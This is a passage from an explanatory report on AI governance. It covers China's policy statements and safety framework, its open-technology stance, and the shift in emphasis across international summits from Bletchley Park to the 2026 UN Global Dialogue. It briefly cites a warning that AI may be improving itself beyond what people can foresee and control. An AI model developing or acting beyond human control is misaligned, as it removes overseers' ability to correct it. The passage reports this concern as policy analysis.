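China's government addresses both kinds of risk together. *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系述评之二* (魏, 周 and colleagues, 2026), a commentary for the state news agency Xinhua, describes a speech President Xi Jinping gave in Shanghai that July. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses. The commentary connects this aim with bias, privacy and the misuse of data. It also repeats Xi's objection to countries that put their own security above everyone else's.

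*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, divides risks into those inside AI systems, those that arise from their use, and wider effects on society. Its preface warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and raises the question of whether its development could exceed what people can foresee and control. The framework's principles include preventing loss of control, but also treating innovation as the first priority.

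The framework is guidance, while China's binding rules mostly cover services and content, including generative AI, labels on AI-made material and chatbots that imitate people. These rules address present harms such as deception, but those on generative AI also require content to uphold "core socialist values", which protects the government from criticism.

China also promotes open technology. *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit* (Tao and Yin, 2026) reports that at the November 2026 summit, Premier Li Qiang supported sharing knowledge and transferring technology to other countries. Poorer countries could gain a great deal from this. But if the models China shares become much more powerful, sharing them is harder to reconcile with Xi's demand for permanent human control, because nobody can recall them after release.

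International AI summits have changed their emphasis considerably since 2023. At Bletchley Park in Britain that November, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that focused particularly on the most advanced models. In Seoul in May 2024, leading companies promised to assess severe risks and set thresholds for unacceptable danger. The Paris summit in 2025 turned towards jobs and investment, and the New Delhi summit continued in that direction in February 2026, with the themes "people, planet and progress".

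Governments at the later summits also wanted investment, growth and access to AI, aims that can conflict with protecting workers as well as with preventing catastrophe. The later summits were therefore not simply a victory for people worried about present harms. The Paris summit could have disappointed supporters of strong rules on facial recognition as well as supporters of strong rules on superintelligence.

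Governments discussed control of AI again in the summer of 2026. According to the World Internet Conference, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the chair's statement from a conference there called for international ways to manage an AI crisis. Earlier that month, the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva. Participants had a preliminary report from the UN's independent scientific panel, which covered social, economic and environmental harms as well as possible catastrophe. According to Xinhua's *联合国报告呼吁尽快完善人工智能治理* (2026), the panel warned that governments that wait for conclusive evidence may act too late, because AI develops faster than the evidence accumulates. The panel can't tell governments which measures to choose, because the UN resolution establishing it requires its reports to be "non-prescriptive".
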